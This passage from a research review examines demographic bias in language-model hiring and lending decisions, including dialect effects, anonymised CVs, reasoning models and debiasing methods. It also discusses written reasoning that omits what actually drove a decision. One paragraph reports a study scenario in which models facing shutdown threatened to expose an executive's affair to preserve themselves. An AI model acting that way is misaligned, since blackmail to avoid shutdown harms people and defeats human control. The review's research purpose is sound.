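Comparing the versions side by side also tended to widen the gap without a label, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3, although some Llama models did not show this consistently. The two versions of a tweet differ only in dialect, so it stands out more than it would between two real applicants. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard one. This narrowed the gap on about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it on eight when the model compared them.

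Preference tuning could add to the problem if reward models give higher scores to standard English. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models on answers that software had translated into African American English. All 17 scored the standard versions higher. On pairs written by people, however, nine gave higher scores to African American English, six gave higher scores to standard English and two showed no clear difference. The software's translations may have scored lower because they read awkwardly. A bias towards standard English would also mainly affect how a language model writes, not how it judges people.

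### Asking about bias indirectly

A stereotype can also persist when the group is obvious but the question doesn't seem to be about prejudice. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight post-trained models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 did well on the usual tests. For example, when BBQ questions lacked the information needed to answer, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

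The researchers then gave the models two names or groups and a list of words, and asked them to match each word to one of the two. With Julia and Ben and words about weddings and offices, the score is:

bias = share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about offices − 1

The score is 0 if Julia and Ben each get an even mix of wedding and office words, and 1 if Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words. If each gets seven words, six of them stereotypical, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.71. In one example, GPT-4 matched all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Across the eight models, the associations were stereotypical for 19 of the 21 subjects tested.

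In the decision test, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 recommended the white candidate for the executive job more often. Across all subjects, decisions were less biased than word associations, and GPT-4's decisions were less biased still when it answered a yes-or-no question about one person.

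This result is compatible with the audits in which models favour Black names. In those audits, the model usually judges whether someone should get a particular job, while here it had to decide which person suited the better job and which the worse one. Employers give a model the second kind of task when they use it to direct applicants to vacancies.

GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. A one-unit increase in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. But the model matched the words and then made its decisions in the same prompt, so it may partly have been staying consistent with what it had just written.

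### CVs with hobbies but no names

The experiments on dialect and word association used little or no information about qualifications. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used full CVs without names in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore, none of which required a particular language, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one CV for each. They then made 40 new versions of each CV by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The section suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two sexes, with five different lists for each of the eight combinations. Including the originals, there were 4,100 CVs.

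When asked to guess ethnicity and gender from these clues, models had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of at least 0.925 for ethnicity and at least 0.911 for gender. Identifying ethnicity depended almost entirely on languages. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The model identified gender mostly from activities and hobbies, such as building computers or baking. People in Singapore who saw the full lists did about as well as the models.

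Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged the CVs in two formats. In the first, the models compared each CV with the original without the extra section, in both orders, and ties counted as half a win. In the second, the models scored each CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the highest score for the job. They ran both formats with and without asking the models for a short rationale.

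In the direct comparisons, the CVs with the extra section won about 60% of the time, so adding one helped every ethnic group on average. It helped Chinese candidates most. The gap between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points per model in the direct comparisons and 6.3 points in the scoring format.

The models broadly agreed on how to rank the eight groups. This is better evidence of bias than the gap between the best and worst groups, because random differences would also produce a gap. Agreement was between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Chinese men ranked 1.3 out of 8 on average in direct comparisons and 2.3 in scoring, while Indian and Malay candidates usually ranked near the bottom.

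The models also often gave equivalent CVs different scores. Each group reached the top score for a job only about 30% of the time, whereas identical scores would have put every group at 100%. The groups differed from each other by much less than that gap, so the result mostly shows that small changes in a CV change its score.

The gender results differ from those of most name-based audits. In the scoring format, CVs that implied a man ranked about one place above those that implied a woman in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparisons, men ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but lower among Malay and Indian ones. A model that favours women's names may therefore not favour women when only their hobbies indicate their gender, though the experiment did not test the same CVs with names.

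Asking models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the gap between groups. The average gap rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in scoring. But it shrank in nine models and grew in nine in direct comparisons, and shrank in eight and grew in ten in scoring. No test for a consistent direction was significant, so the paper's suggestion that explanations may amplify bias holds at most for particular models.

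### What the extra lines reveal about a candidate

The experiment assumes that the extra lines are irrelevant to the job and that a fair model would therefore ignore them, which is debatable. Membership of a robotics club suggests technical interest, and a model that credits it may be assessing the candidate rather than guessing at ethnicity. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the ethnic groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations.

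In their published lists, some groups received more impressive activities than others, which is a more serious problem. The table shows how many of each group's ten lists include a post such as captain, president or sergeant, and how many include a third language. The win rates come from the direct comparisons without a rationale, averaged over all jobs.

| Ethnicity implied | Win rate against the original CV | Lists with a leadership post | Lists with a third language |
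|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Caucasian | 60% | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Malay | 59% | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Indian | 58% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Four of the five lists for Chinese men include a leadership post, and none of those for Malay or Indian men does. Some of the gap between ethnic groups may therefore be credit for leadership or languages. A similar order across occupations doesn't rule this out, because employers value leadership in most occupations. Leadership posts cannot explain why men ranked higher in scoring, however, since the women's lists contain six and the men's five.

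The researchers avoided most of this difficulty in a smaller test, where they gave four models CVs with only a line stating languages added. The version that suggested a Chinese candidate won most often in all four, but the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points in Mistral Small to 13.3 in GPT-5 mini.

A language can be a real qualification as well as a signal of ethnicity. About 74% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could help someone who deals with customers, even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. It is much less useful to a software engineer who works in English. Researchers could separate the effect of usefulness from that of ethnicity by comparing models' judgements for jobs with and without customer contact, or by stating that a candidate of another ethnicity speaks Mandarin.

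### What removing names achieves

Even when names are removed, a model can still infer applicants' demographics from the rest of the application. Removing names could even leave some applicants worse off. If a model slightly favours Black names but penalises African American English, hiding the name removes the advantage and leaves the penalty. An employer that tests its model only by swapping names would miss this penalty.

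The employer could also delete languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies unless the job calls for them. In the Singapore experiment, the models then identified ethnicity and gender only slightly better than chance. Real CVs would still contain other clues, such as schools, employers and addresses, and deleting every clue would remove much of the evidence of merit. The loss would be greatest for school leavers, who may have little besides a club or some volunteering to show what they can do.

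Alternatively, the employer could keep these lines and test how the model responds to them, for example by replacing a mosque with a temple in the same volunteering role. The two versions would describe the same work but imply different things about the candidate's religion and ethnicity.

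## What reasoning training does, and what written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could reduce bias if it made them weigh the evidence more carefully. If the text were a full record of the decision, an employer could also check it for prejudice. The few experiments that have tested either idea on job applicants found that models still favoured some groups, often without giving group membership as a reason.

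### Three meanings of reasoning

An employer can ask an ordinary model to write out its reasoning before it answers, for example by adding "think step by step" to the prompt. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it changes what the model writes without retraining the model. Tan and colleagues suggest that asking for a rationale can amplify bias on anonymised CVs, though the average gap between groups rose only slightly in their experiment.

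Other models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. The developer has already trained the model to reason, and its weights are the same in both modes. Comparing the modes therefore shows the effect of writing the reasoning down, but only in a model that has learned to do so.

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, so it could alter the model's judgements even when the model answers immediately. To isolate the effect of this training, researchers need to compare two copies of one model that differ only in whether they received it, testing each with and without written reasoning. Most studies instead compare an ordinary model that answers immediately with a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning first, so any difference could come from the training, the written reasoning or both.

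The Olmo 3 checkpoints come closest to the right comparison. RLVR barely changed how the model treated any group, but these checkpoints are from the version that answers without long reasoning.

### The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3

The hiring test by Wang and colleagues includes Qwen3 at two sizes, 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version, which reasons first. The two 30-billion-parameter versions share a base model, so differences in the original training text can't explain any gap between them.

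All four Qwen3 versions favour women, as does every other post-trained model in the test, so the preference doesn't depend on reasoning training and persists after it. All but two of the post-trained models favour Black candidates, so at least two of the four Qwen3 versions do. The direction of the disability results varies by model.

Wang and colleagues show individual models' results in a chart but do not test whether the Instruct and Thinking versions differ. Their data should be sufficient for that test, since each model made 70,800 choices. By a rough calculation, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.04 in the log discrimination ratio for women, or a third of the average preference.

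Even a clear difference between the two versions would have several possible causes. They share a base model but may have had different SFT or preference data, and only the Thinking version writes out its reasoning before choosing.

### Reasoning models on tests of stereotypes

Most other comparisons of ordinary and reasoning models measure stereotypes, not decisions about candidates. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three ordinary post-trained models with counterparts that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. It tested them on the BBQ questions about stereotypes. Some of these questions leave out the information needed to answer them, and the correct choice is then "unknown".

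The bias score for questions that lack information is the difference between the share of answers that fit the stereotype and the share that go against it. The score for the other questions is the difference in accuracy between those whose correct answer fits the stereotype and those whose correct answer doesn't. Both scores are absolute values, so they don't show the direction of the difference. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

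| Model | Accuracy, information missing | Bias, information missing | Accuracy, information given | Bias, information given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.9 | 3.4 | 83.6 | 10.8 |
| Its reasoning counterpart | 84.3 | 6.6 | 86.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 7.1 | 87.7 | 5.4 |
| Its reasoning counterpart | 78.9 | 7.9 | 90.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.7 | 1.0 | 89.7 | 3.7 |
| Its reasoning counterpart | 91.7 | 5.2 | 95.4 | 1.2 |

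The reasoning models were less accurate and more biased in all three comparisons when information was missing, but more accurate in all three and less biased in two when it was present.

The figures suggest that the extra bias came from guessing more often, not from more stereotyped guesses. Qwen2.5 7B named a person in 7.1% of the questions that lacked the information to answer, and its bias score of 3.4 means that about 74% of those guesses matched the stereotype. Its reasoning counterpart guessed in 15.7% of cases, and about 71% of those guesses matched the stereotype. The other two pairs show the same pattern. Reasoning seems to have made these models more willing to reach a conclusion, which helps when they have enough evidence but adds bias when they don't. A recruiter who makes a model choose between two equal candidates is asking it to decide without that evidence.

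Luo and colleagues then stopped two of the reasoning models from reasoning by starting their answers with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. Average accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points and bias increased. This doesn't show that the training had made the models fairer, because a model trained to reason first may perform badly simply because answering without reasoning differs from how it was trained. Luo and colleagues also warn that the ordinary and reasoning models differ in training data and objectives, so the reasoning itself may not explain the gaps in the table.

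People who read 300 of the wrong answers found that 85% repeated a stereotype as a justification and 74% added information that was not in the question. Such sentences also appear before correct answers, but less often. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025), an earlier comparison of DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary ones, found that reasoning that led to a correct answer could contain one or two biased steps. Sometimes the model brought up a stereotype, rejected it and returned to the facts. A stereotype in the reasoning therefore suggests that the answer may be biased, but doesn't prove it.

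Turning on reasoning can also reduce bias, at least in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used the word-matching test on which GPT-4 had shown stereotypes. A score of zero on this test means no bias. They ran it 50 times per model for each of 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| Model | What changed | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
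|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Thinking mode switched on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking mode switched on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | One model replaced by another | 0.413 | 0.130 |

None of the four comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training. The overall average, which fell from 0.488 to 0.299, combines the effects of prompting, a thinking mode and a change of model. Only the Claude and Gemini results show the effect of a thinking mode, and they conflict. The OpenAI result could reflect any difference between GPT-4.1 and o3.

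Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside positive or negative words. Reasoning did not significantly change how any of the models matched these words, so it probably doesn't weaken all learned associations. More likely, reasoning helps Claude and o3 recognise stereotypes that their training discourages. It had its largest effects on well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt and gender with careers, and almost none on words for skin tone such as "dark" and "light", which have many other uses. If so, reasoning may help less with a CV, where a name or a hobby doesn't look like a test of prejudice.

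### A hiring game with invented groups

One experiment has reasoning models make hiring decisions, though in an artificial setting. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a game that psychologists designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional town whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, there is one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The player picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. The applicants have no CVs and differ only in their group.

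The jobs fall into four kinds, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

To measure how far a player sorts groups into different kinds of job, the researchers used a stratification index. For each group, they took the share p of its hires that went to each kind of job and calculated:

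score = 2 − entropy, where entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the four kinds of job)

The index is the average of the four groups' scores. It is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four kinds of job and 2 if each group is hired for only one kind. A group with eight hires in jobs like doctor and two in jobs like janitor scores 1.28. Even fair random choices give an index of about 0.25, because about ten hires per group rarely spread evenly.

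| Who makes the choices | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

People sorted the groups far more than expected by chance, and the leading models sorted them more than people did. Newer and larger models also scored higher than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly.

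Wu and colleagues describe the reasoning models as more extreme than the others, but this fits only one of the two. o3 had the highest score, while DeepSeek-R1 was close to the average. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost as high as o3 without reasoning. Neither reasoning model had a counterpart that differed only in training, so the game provides little evidence that reasoning training makes models more extreme. Asking ordinary models to reason before each choice usually lowered the index slightly, but often by no more than chance could explain.

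### Why early successes decide who gets which job

The explanation comes from research on people. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can form false beliefs about groups when they sensibly repeat what has worked and so never learn about the alternatives.

Suppose a player starts with no opinion and estimates each group's chance of success in a kind of job as:

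estimate = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

The player's estimated chance of success starts at 1/2 for all four groups. The player hires a Tufa doctor, who succeeds, and the estimate for the Tufa rises to 2/3. The others stay at 1/2, so the player hires another Tufa. After two successes the estimate is 3/4, and a failure on the third attempt would lower it only to 3/5. The player keeps hiring Tufa doctors and never finds out that an Aima would have done equally well.

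If the first Tufa doctor had failed, which happens one time in ten, the estimate would have dropped to 1/3. The player would have moved on to another group and might never have come back. The models may not use this formula, but any player who mostly repeats past successes will behave similarly.

Repeating successes also doesn't lower the player's average score in this game, because every strategy earns an average of 0.9 × 40 = 36 points. The feedback therefore never penalises the sorting, even though the sorting harms the Aima, Reku and Weki who wanted to be doctors.

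When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, most first attempts failed, which gave the models more reason to try other groups. Sorting decreased, as expected under this explanation, but unevenly. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it reasoned first but still 1.23 when it answered directly. With more realistic odds, ranging from 6% to 87% by job, GPT-4o scored 0.60 when it reasoned first and 0.82 when it answered directly.

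Making the models' output more random had no significant effect on three of the four models tested, and the fourth remained above the human score.

### How this differs from bias learned from text

A model can learn from its training text that secretaries tend to be women, but it can't have read about the Tufa. To check that the names carried no hidden associations, the researchers gave five of the models single vacancies with no history. The index, calculated from 400 such choices per model and prompt, ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and they compared it with the 0.25 expected from random choices.

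That comparison uses too high a baseline, because 0.25 applies to a game of 40 choices. With 400 random choices divided equally between the groups, the index should be about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.23 when answering directly could therefore reflect a slight initial preference. Its pattern of assignments also varied less between games than any other model's. But 0.23 is far below the 1.79 it reached with a history of earlier hires, and for most models the group that got the best jobs changed from game to game.

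Testing a model with a counterfactual pair at the start of the game would miss this kind of bias, because the model would look nearly neutral. Twenty rounds later it might strongly favour the Tufa for medical jobs, while another copy of the same model favoured the Weki. To detect this, an auditor would have to run whole sequences of decisions with feedback, many times over. Removing prejudiced text from the training data would not help, since the model forms the preference after training, from its own record of decisions and feedback.

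The effect requires a model that has information about how its earlier choices turned out. It could arise in an AI agent that manages recruitment over months and keeps notes on which hires succeeded, but not when an employer submits each application separately with no record of past hires.

Real applications also contain much more than a group label. In a version of the game about settling refugees in Canadian cities, Wu and colleagues added each person's age and education. Most models then sorted people less by ethnic group, and the index fell by 0.70 on average when both details were present. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape instead lowered it by only 0.42, so useful information helped more than irrelevant detail. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.6.

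### Fairness instructions and a bonus for variety

Wu and colleagues also tried prompting the models to be fair. One prompt added "Try to be fair in your decisions", another described the town as valuing diversity, and a third told the model that it valued equality and fairness. These changes helped in some cases but not reliably.

Changing the incentives worked much better. The mayor now gave a bonus for each hire, equal to 1 ÷ (1 + the number of earlier hires from the same group in the same kind of job). The bonus was one point for the first Tufa hired into a medical job, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third.

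If each kind of job has ten vacancies, hiring the same group for all ten earns a total bonus of 2.9 points, while spreading the hires across groups as evenly as possible earns 6.7. Over the four kinds of job, spreading the hires adds about 15 points, which is large compared with the 36 points a player can expect from successful hires. With this bonus, almost all the models except Gemini sorted the groups less than random assignment would.

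The bonus rewards almost exactly what the stratification index measures, so this result mainly shows that models pursue the goal they are given. It doesn't show that they stopped forming beliefs about the groups. If groups really do differ in their success at a job, for example because of education, the bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires, as it did in a test where each group was suited to one kind of job. An employer that copied the idea would have to treat applicants differently by group to make outcomes more equal, so the two meanings of bias would conflict.

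### Decisions without a stated demographic reason

In the hiring game, the models' records explain their choices fairly well. With a real CV, an employer might look for the explanation in the model's written reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how often that reasoning leaves out something that changed the decision.

In the hiring part of the study, seven models read 1,336 combinations of a CV and a job description, reasoned in writing, and decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers changed one attribute at a time, for instance by swapping pronouns or first names, and looked for cases where the decision changed. An attribute counted as an unstated influence if it met two conditions:

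- Changing it altered decisions more often in one direction than in the other, by more than chance could explain.
- In the cases where the decision changed, no more than 30% of the responses cited it as a reason.

Another language model judged whether a response cited the attribute. A response that dismissed the attribute as irrelevant counted as citing it, but one that only repeated a line from the CV did not.

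Five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured Black candidates, usually without giving gender or race as a reason. The effects ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, accepted Black candidates between 3.5 and 5.1 points more often, depending on how the researchers signalled race. It also accepted Spanish speakers 4.0 points more often, again usually without giving that as a reason.

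In many other tests, the models cited the attribute too often for it to qualify as an unstated influence. For Claude Sonnet 4, whether gender qualified depended on the test used to change it, so a model can state the same preference in one case and not in another. The 30% limit is also a choice, and a stricter one would have left fewer unstated influences.

A loan application in the same study shows how a model's written reasoning can change without mentioning the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 read two versions with identical finances, one with an added sentence about the applicant's religion. Its written reason for rejecting one was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, while its reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more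 often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared. A lender can refuse someone because of debt or accept them despite it, and a method that scores reasoning steps for fairness would flag little in either explanation.

### Tracing a name's effect through the reasoning

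*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how a candidate's name changes reasoning that never refers to it, using Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The CVs came from a dataset by Karvonen and Marks, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, and the vacancy was for a mid-level job in information technology. The study used eight prompts from that dataset on which the model's answers often varied, with an average of 46% "yes" answers. Each CV appeared under four names, suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man.

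The experiment had four steps:

1. The model wrote its reasoning and answered "yes" or "no" to an interview 500 times for each CV and name, which makes 16,000 pieces of reasoning in all.
2. For every sentence in each one, the researchers cut the text off at that point and had the model continue from there to a new answer. They did this once per sentence.
3. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral ones and grouped similar sentences from the same CV into clusters.
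4. They calculated how much the chance of a "yes" changed when the model wrote a sentence from each cluster.

effect of a sentence = chance of "yes" just after it − chance of "yes" just before it

A single continuation gives only one "yes" or "no", so it reveals almost nothing about one sentence. But averaging over a cluster of similar sentences from many pieces of reasoning gives a usable estimate.

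This method is better than checking which sentences appear before a "no". The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a "no" 99% of the time, but it has almost no effect because the answer is already settled by then.

The table shows some of the results for the Black woman compared with the white man. The last column converts the published log ratios, assuming they use natural logarithms.

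| Sentence | CV | Change in the chance of "yes", in points | How often it appears for the Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | 7 | +7.5 | 21% more often |
| The same sentence | 73 | +6.2 | 16% more often |
| The same sentence | 61 | +5.4 | 24% more often |
| "He's managed teams, projects, and budgets." | 13 | +3.6 | 10% more often |
| "Wait, Director is usually a higher-level position." | 7 | −1.8 | 15% less often |
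| "He's a Managing Member and CTO." | 69 | −3.4 | 11% less often |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | 73 | −5.9 | 28% more often |

The sentence about interviewing lowers the standard by limiting the decision to whether to interview the candidate, not whether to give them the job. Qwen3-8B tended to write it more often for the Black woman, and to write that a past job was too senior more often for the white man. None of the sentences mentions race or sex, and all of them could appear in a fair assessment.

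The last row and several others go the other way. Across all the clusters, there was a weak correlation (0.25), unlikely to be chance, between a sentence's effect and how much more often it appeared for the Black woman. On average, sentences that helped a candidate appeared somewhat more often for her, even though the CVs were identical.

Each sentence contributes little to the gap between candidates. If the sentence about interviewing appeared in 40 of every 100 pieces of reasoning about the white man with CV 7, it would appear in about 48 of every 100 about the Black woman. Each appearance raises the chance of an interview by 7.5 points, so eight extra appearances in 100 raise her overall chance by only 0.6 points. A larger gap would require many such differences.

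Macar and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the total gap these differences explain. This method compares the gap before and after adjusting for the kinds of sentences that appear in the reasoning. On average over the eight CVs, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the gap, so a 10-point lead for the Black woman would shrink to about 2 points among pieces of reasoning with the same kinds of sentences. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight CVs.

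The 77.5% figure is less secure than the sentence effects, because this part of the analysis did not use the new continuations. A sentence can appear alongside a "yes" because it helped produce that answer or because the model was already leaning towards it. If any cluster consisted of sentences that just announced the decision, it would account for much of the gap without having caused it.

The experiment also covers only one small model, one kind of job, and CVs chosen because the model was undecided about them. The same differences in wording might never change the answer for a clearly strong or weak candidate.

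### How a hidden influence accumulates

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows more directly that information can affect a model's answer through its written reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention that information. A reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. On 40 questions, a hint towards a wrong answer made the model choose that answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each of these questions, the researchers selected one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

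They then copied the start of that reasoning into a prompt that contained no hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this, copying one more sentence each time. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, it must have influenced the answer through the copied reasoning.

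The hint affected which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered. The word "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. No sentence contained an obvious falsehood that the model would have noticed and corrected. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They regard the text as real but biased reasoning, not as a cover story written after the decision.

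A name in an application can work in the same way. It stays in the prompt while the model writes every sentence, so it can slightly change which qualification the model mentions next and how favourably the model describes it. The model then bases its answer on text that includes those choices.

### Why silence about race proves little

Reasoning that never mentions race would be good evidence of a race-neutral decision only if race usually came up when it mattered. The loan experiment gives an idea of how weak the evidence is. When religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, about 88% of the responses did not cite it. Suppose that a model never cites religion when it has no influence, and that before reading a response an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that religion changed the decision. After reading one that doesn't cite it, the auditor should lower that estimate only slightly:

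0.876 ÷ (0.876 + 1) = 47%

Macar and colleagues note that models hardly ever mention ethnicity or gender when they evaluate CVs. An employer could therefore read thousands of explanations without seeing either mentioned, and reading more would add little evidence about whether they influenced the model's judgements.

The reasons that do appear can also mislead. Macar and colleagues describe sentences about overqualification as among the most damaging to a candidate, but in four of the eight CVs, "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the chance of an interview by 1.0 to 1.3 points. The model may already have marked the candidate down when it noted a senior job title, and the word "maybe" may then have softened the objection. A recruiter who read only the text would probably think that sentence explained a rejection.

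Some motives that models state in their reasoning have almost no effect on their decisions. Macar and colleagues also tested a fictional scenario in which a company plans to shut a model down, and the model discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair, and their reasoning included statements that their own survival came first. When the researchers had the models rewrite the reasoning until no such statement remained, the decision to threaten the executive barely changed. Similarly, a sentence about diversity in a model's reasoning would not prove that diversity decided who got the interview.

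Written reasoning is still useful once a test has found a gap. An employer can submit the same application many times under different names, compare the decisions, and read the reasoning to see which qualifications the model treats differently. For the CVs in this experiment, the employer would find that the standard for seniority differed, and could define that standard in the job description.

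## Training and prompting methods meant to reduce the bias

An employer that finds a gap between groups can change its prompt. If it also controls the model, it can alter the model's internal calculations, retrain it on different examples or rewards, or combine several of its answers into one decision. Each approach has narrowed gaps in published tests. But only the tests of prompts and internal changes involved decisions about whether to interview someone, and none of the studies below reports separate results for age or disability.

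### Telling the model not to discriminate

Tamkin and colleagues (2023), who wrote the DiscrimEval questions, found that models treated groups more alike when the prompt warned that discrimination was illegal. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested whether such warnings still work when the prompt looks more like an employer's.

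Researchers took just over 110 real CVs from information technology, made versions of each with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias: a brief reminder of the law, Tamkin and colleagues' longer warning, a request to look for hidden assumptions, or several paragraphs on equal opportunity. The prompts came in two versions. The short one contained little else but the CV, while the realistic one also named Meta as the employer, gave the job's location, and included the description of the company's culture from its careers page.

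The table shows gaps in interview rates, in percentage points, calculated from the published rates and averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means a higher interview rate for Black candidates or women.

| Model | Race, short prompt | Race, with Meta's details | Gender, short prompt | Gender, with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
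| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |

Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about welcoming people from all backgrounds from the text of Meta's careers page, because these could have prompted the models to favour Black candidates and women. The gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same size. The gaps also favoured the same groups when the employer was Palantir and the job was in Texas.

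Part of the contrast between the prompts comes from how many candidates the models accept. Mistral accepted about 87% of candidates with the short prompt and about 40% with Meta's details, so many more of its decisions were close when it had the details. By a rough calculation, the preference behind the 11.6-point gap with the details would produce a gap of about 5.6 points at an acceptance rate of 87%. The gap with the short prompt was 1.9 points, so the details seem to have strengthened the preference, but by less than a direct comparison of the two gaps would imply.

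Every run included an instruction against bias, so the experiment doesn't show how much, if at all, the instructions reduced the gaps. No wording was best for every model. With Tamkin and colleagues' warning, Mistral's racial gap was 4.1 points, the smallest of its four results, but Gemini's was 10.8, the second largest of its four.

Other changes to the prompt also mattered. When the three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap fell to about zero for Gemini and to 3.8 points for GPT-4o. It rose again, to 7.2 and 4.6 points, when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. (The Claude results are harder to compare, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under this rule and the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.)

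A gap of a given size is also more serious when the standard is strict and few candidates are accepted. When told to look for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of women and 6.3% of men, so women were twice as likely to get an interview even though the gap was only about six points.

Instructions to be fair were similarly unreliable in Wu and colleagues' hiring game. An employer can still include one, since doing so takes almost no effort, but needs to test it with the exact prompt it will use, including the company description and any limit on the number of interviews.

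### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts about Black and white people tend to differ along a particular direction in that space. The method finds this direction and moves every point to the same position along it:

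1. The model reads invented scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues, in versions about Black and white people. At each layer, the researchers average its internal numbers for each group.
2. They subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. They measure how far each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint, b.
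4. When the model reads a CV, they correct its internal numbers v at every token and layer:

v′ = v − (position of v along u − b) × u

Suppose the white average lies at 3 along the race direction and the Black average at 1, so the midpoint b is 2. Whether a CV puts the model at 2.8 or 1.3 along that direction, the edit moves it to 2. Everything at right angles to the race direction stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender.

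The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so it could be tested only on the four open models. The table compares results before and after the change, with Meta's details in the prompt. The gaps are again averages over the four instructions.

| Model | Racial gap, names | Racial gap, college | Share of candidates accepted | Score on a broad knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
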